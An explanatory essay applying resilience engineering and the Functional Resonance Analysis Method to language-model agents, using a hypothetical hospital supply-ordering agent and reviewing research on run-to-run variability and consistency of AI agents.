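# Language-model agents as adaptive performers in resilience engineering

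## How does resilience engineering describe everyday work?

Resilience engineering is a field of safety research that explains safety by how people and organisations adjust their work to conditions that no procedure fully covers. It developed in the 2000s, after some researchers had come to doubt that accident models built around failed components could explain accidents in workplaces as complex as a hospital. Its best-known modelling tool is the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel published the method's basic principles in 2004 and a book on it in 2012. He and his colleagues wrote about adjustment mostly with people in mind, alone or in organisations. Software built on language models now does some of the same work and chooses its own steps, so it is an open question how far their account of everyday work applies to such software.

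### Why study work that goes well?

*From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015), a white paper for health care, argues that safety work misses most of what there is to learn because it usually begins with something that went wrong. If one operation in 10,000 fails, regulators demand a report on the failure, but hardly anyone asks how the other 9,999 succeeded. The failure rate in hospitals is far higher, from a few per cent to 10 per cent of patients depending on how one counts, but success is still the usual case. The paper uses the name Safety-I for the view that safety means having as few things as possible go wrong. It proposes an alternative, Safety-II, in which safety means that as many things as possible go right, and an investigator's first job is to find out how the work normally succeeds.

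No hospital can write down in advance what a clinician should do in every situation, and nobody could follow such a procedure if it existed. A guideline on headache or asthma can run to fifty pages or more, and a doctor who read all of it for each patient in the emergency department would have almost no time left to treat anyone. So staff adapt their work to the patient, the hour and the equipment at hand. These adjustments usually work, but occasionally one turns out badly even though the person did nothing unusual that day. An investigator who looks only at that day will call the adjustment an error without noticing how often it had worked before. Hollnagel and colleagues conclude that a manager who suppresses variation also suppresses what makes work succeed. They add that small everyday events happen often enough to watch and are simple enough to change, whereas major accidents are rare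 and hard to explain.

Leveson (2020) disputes the contrast between Safety-I and Safety-II in *Safety III*, arguing that what Hollnagel describes as Safety-I has "very little or no resemblance" to what safety engineers do today or have done for at least 70 years. She edited an early book on resilience engineering with Hollnagel and David Woods. Her objection is more about the history of safety engineering than about the claim that people adjust, which could be true whatever engineers did before. The white paper is also inconsistent. It claims in one place that "safety cannot be managed by imposing constraints on normal work", but in another that Safety-I and Safety-II are complementary and that familiar methods are adequate for the majority of adverse events. The milder position is easier to defend, and it leaves open how much variation a given job can tolerate.

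### Work as imagined and work as done

Resilience engineers describe the gap between procedure and practice as the difference between work as imagined and work as done. Work as imagined is what people assume, openly or tacitly, about how work should go. Work as done is what actually happens, on one occasion or routinely. The distinction goes back to French ergonomists of the 1950s. According to *A FRAM Glossary*, they separated the task (*tâche*), the formal description of a job such as taking a blood sample, from the activity (*activité*), the way somebody carries it out.

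Hollnagel (2017), in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, argues that the gap between work as imagined and work as done can never quite close. Whoever writes a procedure must also imagine the conditions under which people will follow it, and conditions, demands and resources rarely stay the same. Factories that make computer chips or medicines come close to controlling them, but at considerable cost. A person who plans her own day notices by noon that the plan has slipped and changes it. The problem is worse when she plans the work of others in another place and at another time, because she gets little or no such feedback. Hollnagel therefore advises managers to find out what shapes the work and keep its variation within acceptable limits, rather than force practice back to the procedure or keep rewriting the procedure to match practice.

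*Understanding and using the ETTO principle* (Hounsgaard, 2018) describes ordinary gaps between work as imagined and work as done in Danish health care. In one case, a general practitioner was supposed to read the full text of a CT scan report but read only the headings, expecting them to include every finding that called for action. The hospital staff's agreed procedure was to put only the main finding there, the one that bore on the suspicion of cancer, and to leave out incidental findings. Another case shows that even people who share a job can be wrong about how the others do it. Six physicians were supposed to sort referrals to a spine clinic as either urgent or normal. In practice, there were also "Urgent +", "Urgent ++", "Urgent +++", and urgent cases that the doctor also walked over to tell the secretary about. Each physician believed that the other five used only the two categories.

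### Efficiency and thoroughness

The doctor who skipped the full text said that doing so saved time for other patients and normally worked. Hollnagel calls the general pattern the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. People can rarely be fully efficient and fully thorough at once, so when the demand for output is high they cut thoroughness until they meet it, and when the demand for safety is high they give up efficiency. AeroSafety World's *Push and Pull* (2009), a review of his book on the subject, repeats his comparison with a wild bird, which must put its head down to find food and lift it to look out for predators.

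Hounsgaard defines thoroughness as carrying out an activity only when one is confident that the conditions for it exist, so that it will achieve its aim and cause no unwanted harm. Efficiency means using no more time, materials, money, staff, and mental or physical effort than a good enough result requires. Too much thoroughness can leave no time to act, while too much efficiency leads to badly prepared actions and missed preconditions. A radar operator deciding whether an approaching aircraft is friend or foe faces both dangers, because a wrong identification or a long wait may be fatal.

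Hounsgaard lists seventeen everyday rules by which people save time, including "It normally works" and "It will be checked later by someone else". Physicians in the spine clinic followed several of these rules. They were expected to assess the CT scan before admission, but normally looked only at the referral and the patient's age. Their target was to assess every referral the same day, and they reasoned that the hospital and the general practitioner had already checked the scan.

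Hollnagel's best evidence that such trade-offs are necessary is the work-to-rule, a form of industrial action in which staff follow every written procedure exactly and output drops. This shows that the procedures alone do not get the work done at its usual pace, but not that any particular shortcut is safe. The principle also does not specify where the balance should lie in a given job, and after an accident it is all too easy to find a shortcut that someone took.

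### The four principles of FRAM

FRAM turns this view of work into a method of analysis. Hollnagel's user handbook, *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (2018), bases the method on four principles.

Resilience engineering assumes an *equivalence of success and failure*, meaning that things go well and go wrong in much the same way. People choose an action by the result they expect, and the action is judged right or wrong only once the actual result is known. Analysts start from this assumption, but it has limits. The white paper acknowledges that some adverse events do come from simple malfunctions.

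No description of a job is complete, so people keep changing how they work to fit the time, tools and information they have and the interruptions they face. Resilience engineering calls these changes *approximate adjustments*. The shortages that make them necessary also make them inexact. They are usually close enough, and other people compensate for the rest.

Variation in one activity is rarely large enough to cause an accident by itself, or even to count as a failure. But variations in several activities can combine, and the emergent outcome may be out of proportion to any of them. When this happens, an investigator looking for a broken part will not find one.

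*Functional resonance* is noticeable variation that arises when small everyday variations in several activities combine and amplify one another. They can also dampen one another. The term is an analogy with physics, where a small push, repeated at the right frequency, can set a bridge swinging. The Danish scans fit this idea. The hospital kept incidental findings out of the heading, the general practitioner read only the heading, and the spine clinic did not look at the scan because two others had. Each habit was reasonable on its own, but together they could let a finding that needed action get past three sets of doctors. Hounsgaard does not report how often this happened.

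The analogy with physics is loose. A hospital has no resonant frequency, and FRAM offers no formula for predicting when variations will add up. Hollnagel describes the method as more qualitative than quantitative, because researchers have no generally accepted way to express this kind of variation in numbers. Some extensions add numbers, but ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024), guidance from the United Nations aviation agency, warns that their results are sometimes hard to compare with those of other methods. It also calls FRAM time-consuming and better suited to systems already in operation than to those still being designed.

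### A ward and its ordering agent

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in response to text. A language-model agent is such a model set up to pursue a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions with software tools. Ordinary software around the model sends it the goal, any standing instructions, a list of the tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns either a request to use one of the tools or a final answer. If it requests a tool, the software runs that tool, adds the result to the record and sends the longer text back, and the model uses the result to choose its next step. This loop ends when the model gives a final answer or the software reaches a limit on steps or cost. A conventional reordering program can also read a stock figure and send an order, but it follows steps that a programmer wrote beforehand,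 whereas the model chooses the agent's steps as it runs.

In a hypothetical hospital ward, a nurse counts the stock at eight every morning and enters the figures in a database. Somebody orders what is running low, the ward manager approves any order above £500, the supplier ships the goods, and an assistant receives them and fills the shelves. For years a clerk did the ordering. When a delivery was late or an item was out of stock, the clerk and the nurses kept the ward supplied by ringing the supplier, substituting a similar item, or borrowing from the next ward. An agent has now taken over the clerk's job. The software starts it at nine each morning and again at four. It can read the stock database, search the supplier's catalogue, send orders and write to the ward manager, but it cannot see the shelves. Its instructions are to keep the ward supplied at a reasonable cost.

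The ward is invented, but its problems are common. In *Real-Time Reporting of Small Operational Failures in Nursing Care*, 160 staff on five hospital units recorded such problems on pocket cards over 429 shifts. They reported 2,391, an average of 5.6 per twelve-hour shift, and a third involved equipment or supplies. The median was three, so some shifts had far more problems than others, and the 43 per cent of staff who did not take part may have had fewer or more. Nursing researchers call the clerk's and nurses' ways of coping "workarounds". *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2013) describes these as ways to get past or temporarily fix what seems to hinder the work, and says that clinicians resort to them because patient care is complex.

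### A FRAM model of the ward

A FRAM analysis has four steps. The analyst first identifies and describes each function, then characterises how the functions' results can vary, and then looks for places where the variations could combine. Finally, the analyst recommends ways to monitor and manage the variations, which may mean encouraging useful variation as well as damping harmful variation.

A function is an activity needed to produce a result, whoever or whatever performs it. Hollnagel names functions with verbs, so the ward's five functions are *to record stock*, *to order supplies*, *to approve large orders*, *to ship goods* and *to receive deliveries*. Under this method, the analyst also labels each function as human, technological or organisational, and assumes by default that technological functions are stable. The analyst then describes a function using up to six aspects. The aspects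 of *to order supplies* could look like this.

| Aspect | Meaning | On the ward | Coupled to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | What the function works on, or what starts it | A stock record below the minimum | *To record stock* |
| Output | The result | A small order, or a large order that needs approval | *To ship goods*; *to approve large orders* |
| Precondition | What must be true beforehand, without itself starting the function | An open account with the supplier | *To open an account* |
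| Resource | What the function needs or uses up while it runs | The supplier's catalogue | *To publish the catalogue* |
| Control | What guides or regulates the function | The ordering rules | *To write the ordering rules* |
| Time | Deadlines, durations and sequence | The supplier's two o'clock cut-off | *To set the delivery timetable* |

The connections between functions follow from their descriptions. Two functions are coupled when the Output of one appears as an aspect of another, and the handbook's rule is that every aspect must have a source. The stock record is thus the Output of the nurse's count and the Input of the agent's ordering. A small order goes directly to the function *to ship goods*. A large order first goes through *to approve large orders*, and the approved order then becomes the Input for shipping. The shipped goods are the Input of *to receive deliveries*, and the nurse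 counts the filled shelves the next morning.

These couplings are only potential. In FRAM, an instantiation of the model is what actually happens on a given day, and it uses only some of the couplings. For example, the approval plays no part on a day without large orders. Within an instantiation, earlier functions are upstream of the later functions they may affect, and those later functions are downstream.

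An analyst could go on tracing where everything comes from indefinitely, so FRAM separates foreground functions from background functions and doesn't require the analyst to describe the Inputs of the background ones. Foreground functions vary in ways that matter to the question under study. Background functions, such as *to write the ordering rules*, supply something the analyst assumes stays constant over the period studied. The analyst doesn't have to assume that the rules are correct. If the hospital began to change its rules every week, *to write the ordering rules* would move to the foreground, and the model would grow because that function's Inputs would then need describing.

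In the second step, the analyst looks at Outputs, because variation inside a function matters only if it affects the Output. An Output can vary because of the function itself, its surroundings, or what it receives from upstream. In the simple version of the method, an Output can come too early, on time, too late or not at all, and it can be precise, acceptable or imprecise. Precision depends on what the next user of the Output needs. An acceptable Output requires some adjustment downstream, and an imprecise one requires checking or interpretation before anyone can rely on it.

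The third step is to work out what happens when such variations combine. For example, each day the ward uses 20 infusion sets, the tubing that carries fluid from a bag into a patient's vein. Under the rules, the agent must order 100 more, at a cost of about £200, when the recorded stock falls below 60. An order sent before two in the afternoon arrives by eight the next morning, and a later one takes a day longer. At eight on Monday, the shelves hold 55 sets.

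Suppose only the count varies. On both Monday and Tuesday, the nurse is busy, estimates an open crate by eye and enters ten sets too many. Monday's record shows 65, so the agent orders nothing. Tuesday's record shows 45, so the agent places an order at nine. The goods arrive on Wednesday morning with 15 sets still on the shelf, and nobody notices a problem.

Suppose instead that the count is right and only the ordering varies. The record shows 55 sets on Monday, and the agent holds the order until its four o'clock run to combine it with an order for gloves and save a delivery charge. As before, the goods arrive on Wednesday morning, when 15 sets are left.

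Now suppose both happen. On Monday the record shows 65 sets and the agent orders nothing. On Tuesday it shows 45, and the same saving on delivery is available. According to the record, a delay is safe because five sets would still be in stock when the delivery arrived on Thursday morning, so the agent waits until four. But the shelves held only 35 sets on Tuesday morning. The nurse's ten extra sets had delayed the order by a day and then made a second day's delay look harmless. The ward runs out on Wednesday afternoon, five sets short of what it needs before Thursday's delivery.

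## Why does FRAM treat machines as stable and people as variable?

An analyst can explain the ward's shortage only if she treats both the nurse's count and the agent's ordering as variable. In FRAM, however, the type she assigns to a function carries an assumption about how much its Output varies, before she has examined the function itself. The count is a human function, so she expects it to vary. The ordering was also a human function when the clerk did it, but software does it now, which makes it a technological function, and she expects those to be stable.

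### The three function types

In Hollnagel's 2018 handbook, a human function is carried out by an individual or a small group, such as triaging a patient. An organisational function is the work of a larger group with an explicit structure, such as an emergency department treating incoming patients. Organisations consist of people, but Hollnagel describes these functions as belonging to the system rather than to anyone working in it. Technological functions are carried out by machines, which he generally takes to include information technology.

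He describes the variability he expects from each type by its frequency (how quickly performance can change) and its amplitude (how large the differences can be). He also lists reasons why each type might vary, some internal to whoever or whatever carries out the function and others in the surroundings.

| Function type | Assumed frequency | Assumed amplitude | Internal sources of variability | External sources of variability |
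|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technological | None of significance | None of significance | Inner workings too complicated to know fully, clearly so in software; wear of physical parts | Poor maintenance; unsuitable operating conditions; faulty sensors; overloading; misuse |
| Human | High | Large | Fatigue, stress, time of day, illness; personality, cognitive style, biased judgement | Peer pressure and unspoken norms; the organisation's standards and expectations; commercial and political considerations |
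| Organisational | Low | Large | Quality of communication; differences in authority; confidence; culture; organisational memory | Customers' demands; supply of resources and spare parts; regulation; commercial pressure; weather |

An analyst who watches a hospital ward for a week will probably see variation in a nurse's work but not in the hospital's purchasing policy, though both can vary a lot. The nurse may count every infusion set on Monday and estimate half a crate by eye on Tuesday, while the policy may stay the same for years and then change completely when a new supplier wins the contract.

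Hollnagel also distinguishes potential variability, which is what might happen under different conditions, from actual variability, which is what to expect in a particular situation. He assumes that people and organisations will actually vary unless their working conditions are ideal, and that machines will not as long as they run under the conditions their designers intended. An analyst therefore needs a reason to treat a machine as variable or a person as stable.

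These types are still in use. According to the *FMV instructions* (2024), the manual for FRAM's modelling software, an analyst can set a function's type to any of the three or leave it "undefined". ICAO's 2024 guidance also describes a system through its human, technological and organisational functions.

### Why machines count as stable

Hollnagel treats technological functions as stable because engineers design them to be predictable and reliable. This assumption is reasonable for most hospital equipment. A hospital would not keep an infusion pump that gave different doses at the same setting.

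*A FRAM Glossary* gives a more theoretical reason, the *bimodal principle*. Under this principle, a technological component or system, such as a light bulb, either works or has failed. People and organisations are *multi-modal*, which means that they perform better or worse at different times but never fail completely. A tired nurse, for example, still counts the stock, but less well. "Never" is an exaggeration, since a nurse can faint and a supplier can go bankrupt, but people spend nearly all their working time somewhere between perfect performance and none. If the principle holds, a working machine gives an analyst of everyday variation little to study. Engineers already have other methods for machines that fail, such as the fault tree, which traces how failures of single components could combine into an accident.

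The contrast between variable people and steady machines is much older than FRAM. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) traces it to Paul Fitts, who pioneered the design of work around human abilities. In 1951 Fitts proposed comparing people with machines on each function to decide which should perform it, and he regarded people as more fallible. The field he helped to found went on to treat human variability as a liability to be reduced through training, design and automation. Hollnagel and Dekker argue that variability is an asset and that few of those remedies would work without it. They reverse Fitts's judgement of people but still describe machines much as he did.

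Their example from the operating theatre shows why that description was reasonable. Richard Cook and David Woods had studied anaesthetic teams that received a new computer system for monitoring patients during heart surgery. The system's standard display did not let the teams follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Technicians therefore plugged in the cables, labelled the channels, zeroed the sensors, assigned the channels to a window with a fixed scale and opened that window on the screen. The staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, although somebody had to rebuild it before each operation. People made all the adjustments in this case, and the machine stayed as its designers had left it.

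FRAM also began with questions about people. *Framing the FRAM* (Patriarca, Di Gravio and colleagues, 2020), a literature review that Hollnagel co-wrote, traces the method to his early work on human error. In 1983 he argued that a theory of action must explain correct performance and mistakes by the same mechanisms. He started to develop FRAM around 2000, and its initials at first stood for Functional Resonance Accident Model. The method therefore needed a good account of why people's performance varies, but had less need of one for machines, which at the time seldom did anything like the technicians' work before an operation.

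### How firm is the assumption?

Hollnagel treats the assumption as a default, to be kept "unless there is reason to believe otherwise", and writes that no type of function is immune to variability. He names software as a clear case of technology that can vary from within, because it is often so complicated inside that nobody really knows how it works.

However, a program can be impossible to understand without being variable. A chess program may be too complicated for anyone to follow and still always play the same move in the same position. Such a program can surprise people, though. Hollnagel and Dekker discuss the two fatal accidents of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which software that the pilots did not know about pushed the aircraft's nose down. The pilots could not have predicted what the aircraft did, but the software was following fixed rules. Hollnagel's remark about software fits cases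 like this one well, but it fits the ward's agent less well, because the agent may take different steps on two mornings when the stock is the same.

*A FRAM Glossary* concedes that the bimodal principle "may admittedly become blurred" in systems that have very many components or depend on software. Functions can come and go, performance can freeze, and sensor readings can drift. According to the glossary, the principle still holds in such systems because each component either works or fails, and the system as a whole is merely too hard to describe.

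This defence is of little use to an analyst, because FRAM is concerned with the Output of a function, and an Output can be better or worse while every component works. When the ward's agent holds an order until four o'clock, the order is later than it could have been, even though the computer's hardware and arithmetic have worked correctly. By the glossary's description, the agent's ordering is multi-modal, like the clerk's.

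Hollnagel also writes that the types themselves follow a long tradition in safety studies and exist mainly for practical reasons rather than because of any deep theoretical insight. *FRAM 2009 Impressions* (2009), a set of informal notes from a workshop of the method's users, describes one practical use. In the procedure Hollnagel presented there, the analyst settled a function's type and then asked which working conditions affect functions of that type. Other participants observed that a function "has little flexibility" when a computer carries it out and more when an organisation does. They also asked whether functions should depend on the three-way split at all, and the notes record no answer. One discussion touched on the related problem that analysts tend to model the person who performs a function instead of the function itself.

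The bigger problem for an agent is that the technological row of the handbook's table has no entry for a machine that changes its behaviour because circumstances have changed. The row lists wear, faults, overload, misuse and the limits of what anyone knows about a technology's inner workings. This fits Hollnagel's account of adjustment, which he credits to individuals, groups and organisations. One of his reasons why work needs adjusting is that "neither humans nor organisations are 'machines'". He does mention an "intelligent" assistant, in his own quotation marks, next to a washing machine as an example of a technical system that does something by itself.

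An analyst can therefore override the default and record that the agent's ordering varies, but if she follows the handbook, she will then look for a fault or a misuse. She will find neither if the agent waited until four to save a delivery charge. She needs to know why the agent waited to decide whether the wait was an adjustment in Hollnagel's sense, but nothing in his list of technological causes would lead her to ask.

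### An older definition based on behaviour

Hollnagel had earlier helped to classify people and machines differently. In 1983 he and David Woods proposed cognitive systems engineering, which studies people and their machines as one working unit. Their paper, reprinted as Hollnagel and Woods (1999), *Cognitive systems engineering*, defined a *cognitive system* by how it behaves. Such a system pursues goals, works by manipulating symbols, and uses knowledge of the world, including rules of thumb, to guide what it does. It adapts, can view a problem in more than one way, and knows enough about itself and its environment to plan and modify its actions. According to the longer quotation in *Engineering 'Cognitive Systems'* (2017), people obviously qualify, as does a person together with a machine, and machines on their own are cognitive systems "potentially if not actually".

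The ward's older type of reordering program would not meet this definition, because it has a threshold but no plan. The agent meets more of it, because it has a goal and can look for a substitute or write to the ward manager if the catalogue shows an item as out of stock. Two parts of the definition are harder to apply. The agent reads and writes text, but the language model computes with numbers in between, so it is debatable whether the agent manipulates symbols in the sense researchers meant in 1983. The agent's knowledge of itself is also limited. It has a record of its own steps during a run, but it gets no information from the ward about how often its past delays have left the shelves short.

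Later versions of the definition dropped the symbols. On a web page last updated in 2007, Hollnagel describes a cognitive system as one that can perform in an orderly manner and control what it does, and he includes "certain kinds of machines or artefacts". The University of St Andrews' *Cognitive Systems Engineering* more formally defines a system as cognitive if it can use experience to change what it does and so meet "anti-entropic" needs, which roughly means keeping things in order when they would otherwise run down. An agent that keeps shelves full while nurses empty them comes close to this, at least within a single run, where the result of each step affects the next.

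The definition of a cognitive system is based on how a system acts, whereas FRAM's types are based on who or what carries out a function. The definition would give an analyst grounds for doubting that the agent is stable, but she could not use it to predict how much the agent will vary, because it includes nothing like frequency or amplitude. For example, a system could meet the definition and still order infusion sets at nine o'clock every time for a year.

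### Functions as automata

David Slater, who has written several notes on FRAM, set the 1983 definition beside a much stricter idea of a machine. Slater (2025), in *The FRAM Function as a Turing Machine*, compares a FRAM function with an *automaton*, a mathematical model of a device that moves between states according to rules. He takes the formal definition from Hollnagel and Dekker:

*A* = (*I*, *O*, *S*, *λ*, *δ*)

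Here *I* is the set of possible inputs, *O* the set of outputs and *S* the set of internal states. The rule *λ*: *S* × *I* → *S* gives the next state for each combination of state and input, and the rule *δ*: *S* × *I* → *O* gives the output.

Suppose the conventional reordering program has two states, "no order open" and "order open", and three possible inputs: a stock figure below 60, a figure of 60 or more, and a recorded delivery. If no order is open and the figure is below 60, *δ* gives the output "order 100 sets" and *λ* moves the program to "order open". In that state, another low figure produces nothing, and a recorded delivery returns the program to "no order open". Each combination of state and input has exactly one result. This is the stability assumption in mathematical form, and it means that any variation in the program's output must come from upstream, for instance from the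 nurse's count.

Slater matches FRAM's Input and Output with *I* and *O*. He likens the states to the processing inside a function, which depends on the Precondition, Resource, Time and Control. He thinks the comparison helps analysts to see functions as active, but he warns that automata do not capture the way people adapt to context, and that describing people and machines alike may credit machines with an adaptability they do not inherently have. He quotes the 1983 definition as an alternative. He prefers FRAM because it describes human and machine functions with the same aspects, which gives analysts a shared vocabulary for both.

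Three days later, in *The Turing Analogy in FRAM* (2025), Slater wrote that Turing machines, the best-known automata, suit deterministic processes that follow rules. He added that an analyst could attach probabilities to the information passing between functions. For example, a low-pressure reading might have a 60 per cent chance of changing a downstream function's state. This relaxes the requirement that each combination of input and state have one result, but the analyst must still list the possible inputs and states beforehand.

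Slater's two notes pair adaptability with people and precision with machines, and a language-model agent does not fit this pairing. Formally, the agent is still an automaton, since it runs on a computer and its input text, together with any random numbers the software uses, determines its output. But nobody could write out its *λ* and *δ*. Hollnagel and Dekker observe that a machine works properly only if a person's response falls into one of the categories it was built to recognise. The conventional program could not use a note in the supplier's catalogue about late deliveries over a holiday unless a programmer had provided a field for such notes. The agent can read the note and order early, but it may also misread or ignore it. The same stock figure can therefore lead to different orders, and knowing that the agent is an automaton does not help an analyst predict which one it will send.

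### Where the default directs an analyst's attention

Treating machines as stable by default saves a great deal of work. The ward's stock database returns the figure that the nurse entered, so an analyst would gain nothing by treating it as a source of everyday variation. Hollnagel writes that because technological functions are relatively stable, the variability of human and organisational functions "is of most interest".

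Treating machines as stable by default also affects where the model ends. *A FRAM Glossary* sets the rule that an analysis continues until no variability is left unexplained, which means until it reaches functions the analyst can assume to be stable. The default gives the analyst a reason to leave any machine in the background of the model, although it does not put every machine there.

Evidence about software is also harder to gather with the handbook's tools. Hollnagel recommends interviewing the people who do the work. His suggested questions include how they adjust an activity to different conditions and what they do when a resource is missing. The clerk could have answered both, and might have mentioned that he sometimes held a small order until the afternoon. For the agent, an analyst would have to read the record of its tool requests and their results, which the interview guide does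 not cover.

Suppose the analyst on the ward labels *to order supplies* as technological and keeps the default. She assumes that an order goes out at nine whenever the recorded stock is below 60, so she enters the Output as on time and precise. She then tests a count that is ten sets too high on Monday and Tuesday, finds that the goods still arrive in time, and concludes that the ward can tolerate a careless count.

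Her conclusion is true only if the agent orders at nine. If it waits until four on the Tuesday, the ward runs out, and her model doesn't include that possibility. An investigator who used the same model after the shortage would find one function that varied, the count, and would probably recommend that nurses count more carefully. An accurate count would have prevented the shortage, but so would a rule that the agent must send any order for low stock before the two o'clock cut-off, and that rule may be easier to keep to on a busy ward. An investigator who assumes that the ordering is stable has no reason to consider such a rule.

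FRAM offers another way to notice the ordering function. Hollnagel suggests that analysts looking for functional resonance start with functions that have many couplings. His example is checking a patient's identity, which has five upstream couplings and three downstream. *To order supplies* has five upstream and two downstream, so it would stand out whatever its type. He treats this as only a first step. The analyst must then judge whether the function's Output actually varies, and if she has no other information about the agent, she falls back on the default for the function's type.

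The handbook does not specify what counts as a reason to believe otherwise. On the ward, the obvious evidence is the supplier's record of when each order arrived. If some orders for infusion sets came in at nine and others at four, the analyst should drop the assumption that the agent is stable. A month of orders that all came in at nine would be weaker evidence for keeping it, because the agent may have had no chance that month to save a delivery charge by waiting.

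## When an agent's behaviour varies, is it chance or adjustment?

If the ward's agent sends some orders at nine and others at four, the analyst cannot tell why from the times alone. The late orders may be *sampling variation*, meaning differences between runs of the same agent on the same task under the same conditions. Or they may be *purposive adjustment*, a change in behaviour that responds to a change in conditions and serves the agent's goal. An agent that orders at nine unless waiting saves a delivery charge is adjusting in this sense.

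The difference matters for FRAM because functional resonance depends on variation that follows a pattern. *A FRAM Glossary* contrasts it with *stochastic resonance*, in which random noise makes a device more sensitive to a weak signal. The variability in functional resonance has regularities that are "characteristic for different types of functions, hence not random or stochastic".

The ward's shortage depended on this kind of regularity. The agent waited that Tuesday because the nurse's overcount made the delay look safe. Given the true count, it would probably have ordered at nine. An agent that waited at random would have been just as likely to wait after an accurate count, so its delay would have coincided with the overcount only by chance. An analyst who mistakes a regular delay for a random one will probably underestimate how often the ward runs out.

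### Where run-to-run differences come from

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. To simplify, suppose the model gives "order now" a probability of 0.7 and "wait until four" 0.3. The agent will then wait in about three runs out of ten, even if the stock, catalogue and instructions are the same each time.

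A setting called *temperature* controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so identical requests should produce identical text, but in practice they often don't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the remaining differences to the way servers handle many requests together.

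Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because 0.1 is too small to register beside 10²⁰, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server groups its users' requests into batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the server adds numbers. The same request can therefore get slightly different probabilities on a busy server than on a quiet one. When two tokens are almost tied, this is enough to change which one is more probable.

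Thinking Machines sent one model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a separate test on a smaller model, the faster of two versions of the fix slowed a job from 26 seconds to 42.

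A hospital that uses a model through an online service cannot control how busy the server is. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) point out in *Identical Runs, Different Results* that the provider may also change the software behind the service at any time. Runs before and after such a change are not strictly under the same conditions, but the hospital may have no way of telling them apart.

The model chooses each step from the whole record so far, so a single different token early in a run can affect everything that follows. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents built on three openly available models. Runs of the same task diverged within the first 1 per cent of their text. Setting the temperature to zero delayed the divergence, from the fifth token to the fifty-sixth for a typical pair of runs by one agent, but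 it did not make success rates vary less from run to run.

In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the agent had to add a feature to Django, a toolkit for building websites. The first 93 tokens of its reasoning were the same in both runs. One run then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first searched a single file and later inserted the new code in the wrong place. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task. The pair illustrates how two runs with the same instructions can end in opposite outcomes, but it cannot prove that the difference in wording decided the result, because the runs could also have diverged at any later token.

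An agent's results can vary more from run to run on longer tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tested agents on office software and reports that one model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another. Scores varied most on tasks that involved several applications, which the paper attributes to their larger number of decision points.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied the same pattern by dividing a model's error into two parts:

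Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias measures how far the average result lies from the right one, and variance measures how widely single runs scatter around that average. An agent that always orders gloves instead of infusion sets has high bias and no variance. For each of a set of coding tasks, researchers separated runs with more actions than the median from those with fewer. The two groups scored about equally well, but variance made up a larger share of the error in the longer runs. Since both groups contained the same tasks, differences in task difficulty cannot explain the result. The direction of cause is less clear, because extra steps may let errors grow, but an agent that has already gone wrong may also need more steps. The models were from 2025, so the size of the effect may differ now.

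The ward's agent makes only a few decisions in each run, so early differences between runs have less time to grow than they do with a coding agent that works for hours.

### How consistently agents repeat a success

An agent that has done a task once may well fail at it the next time. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general web research and airline customer service tasks. Each model attempted each task five times. Their measure of outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)², averaged over all tasks, where *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always or never solves it, and 0.04 if the agent solves it three times out of five.

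Consistency was low for all the models, including the newest. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways of solving a task. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that always solves the same 60 per cent of its tasks is much easier to manage than one that solves each task 60 per cent of the time. With the first, the hospital can learn which orders to pass to a person.

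Most agents fall between perfect consistency and pure chance. One of the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved some tasks reliably and others by luck. It solved 34.4 per cent of its tasks on a single attempt but only 15.5 per cent on all five of five attempts. If it had been perfectly consistent, both figures would have been 34.4 per cent. If every attempt at every task had had the same independent 34.4 per cent chance of success, it would have solved only about 0.5 per cent of the tasks all five times.

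More recent models can be very consistent, at least on some kinds of work. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 tasks on a desktop computer five times each. It completed 42 every time, two four times, and six never. But the same model was much less consistent on game software in *CUA-SWE* (2026), where it solved 62.1 per cent of the tasks at least once in three attempts and 34.5 per cent in all three. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 3.4 per cent of the game tasks all three times. A hospital therefore can't infer an agent's consistency at ordering supplies from its consistency at something else, or from the model's name.

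Overall success rates are usually much steadier than results on single tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of a coding agent whose total score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 100, yet in 16 of the 32 scenarios the agent passed some runs and failed others. In *ReFold* (2026), seven versions of an agent each attempted the same 50 tasks twice at temperature zero. For six of them, the number of tasks solved changed by at most three, even though two to seven tasks went from success to failure and two to seven went from failure to success.

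*AgentPersonaBench* (2026) reports the same pattern for two GPT-6 models in simulated conversations, surveys, websites and apps. Over three repeats, pass rates had a standard deviation of at most two points, but any two repeats agreed on between 74.3 and 92.0 per cent of individual tasks. Some of that disagreement came from the simulated conversation partner and the model that judged the results, so the agents were probably somewhat more consistent than these figures suggest. If the ward manager checks only how many orders went well each month, she may see a constant figure while different orders go wrong each month.

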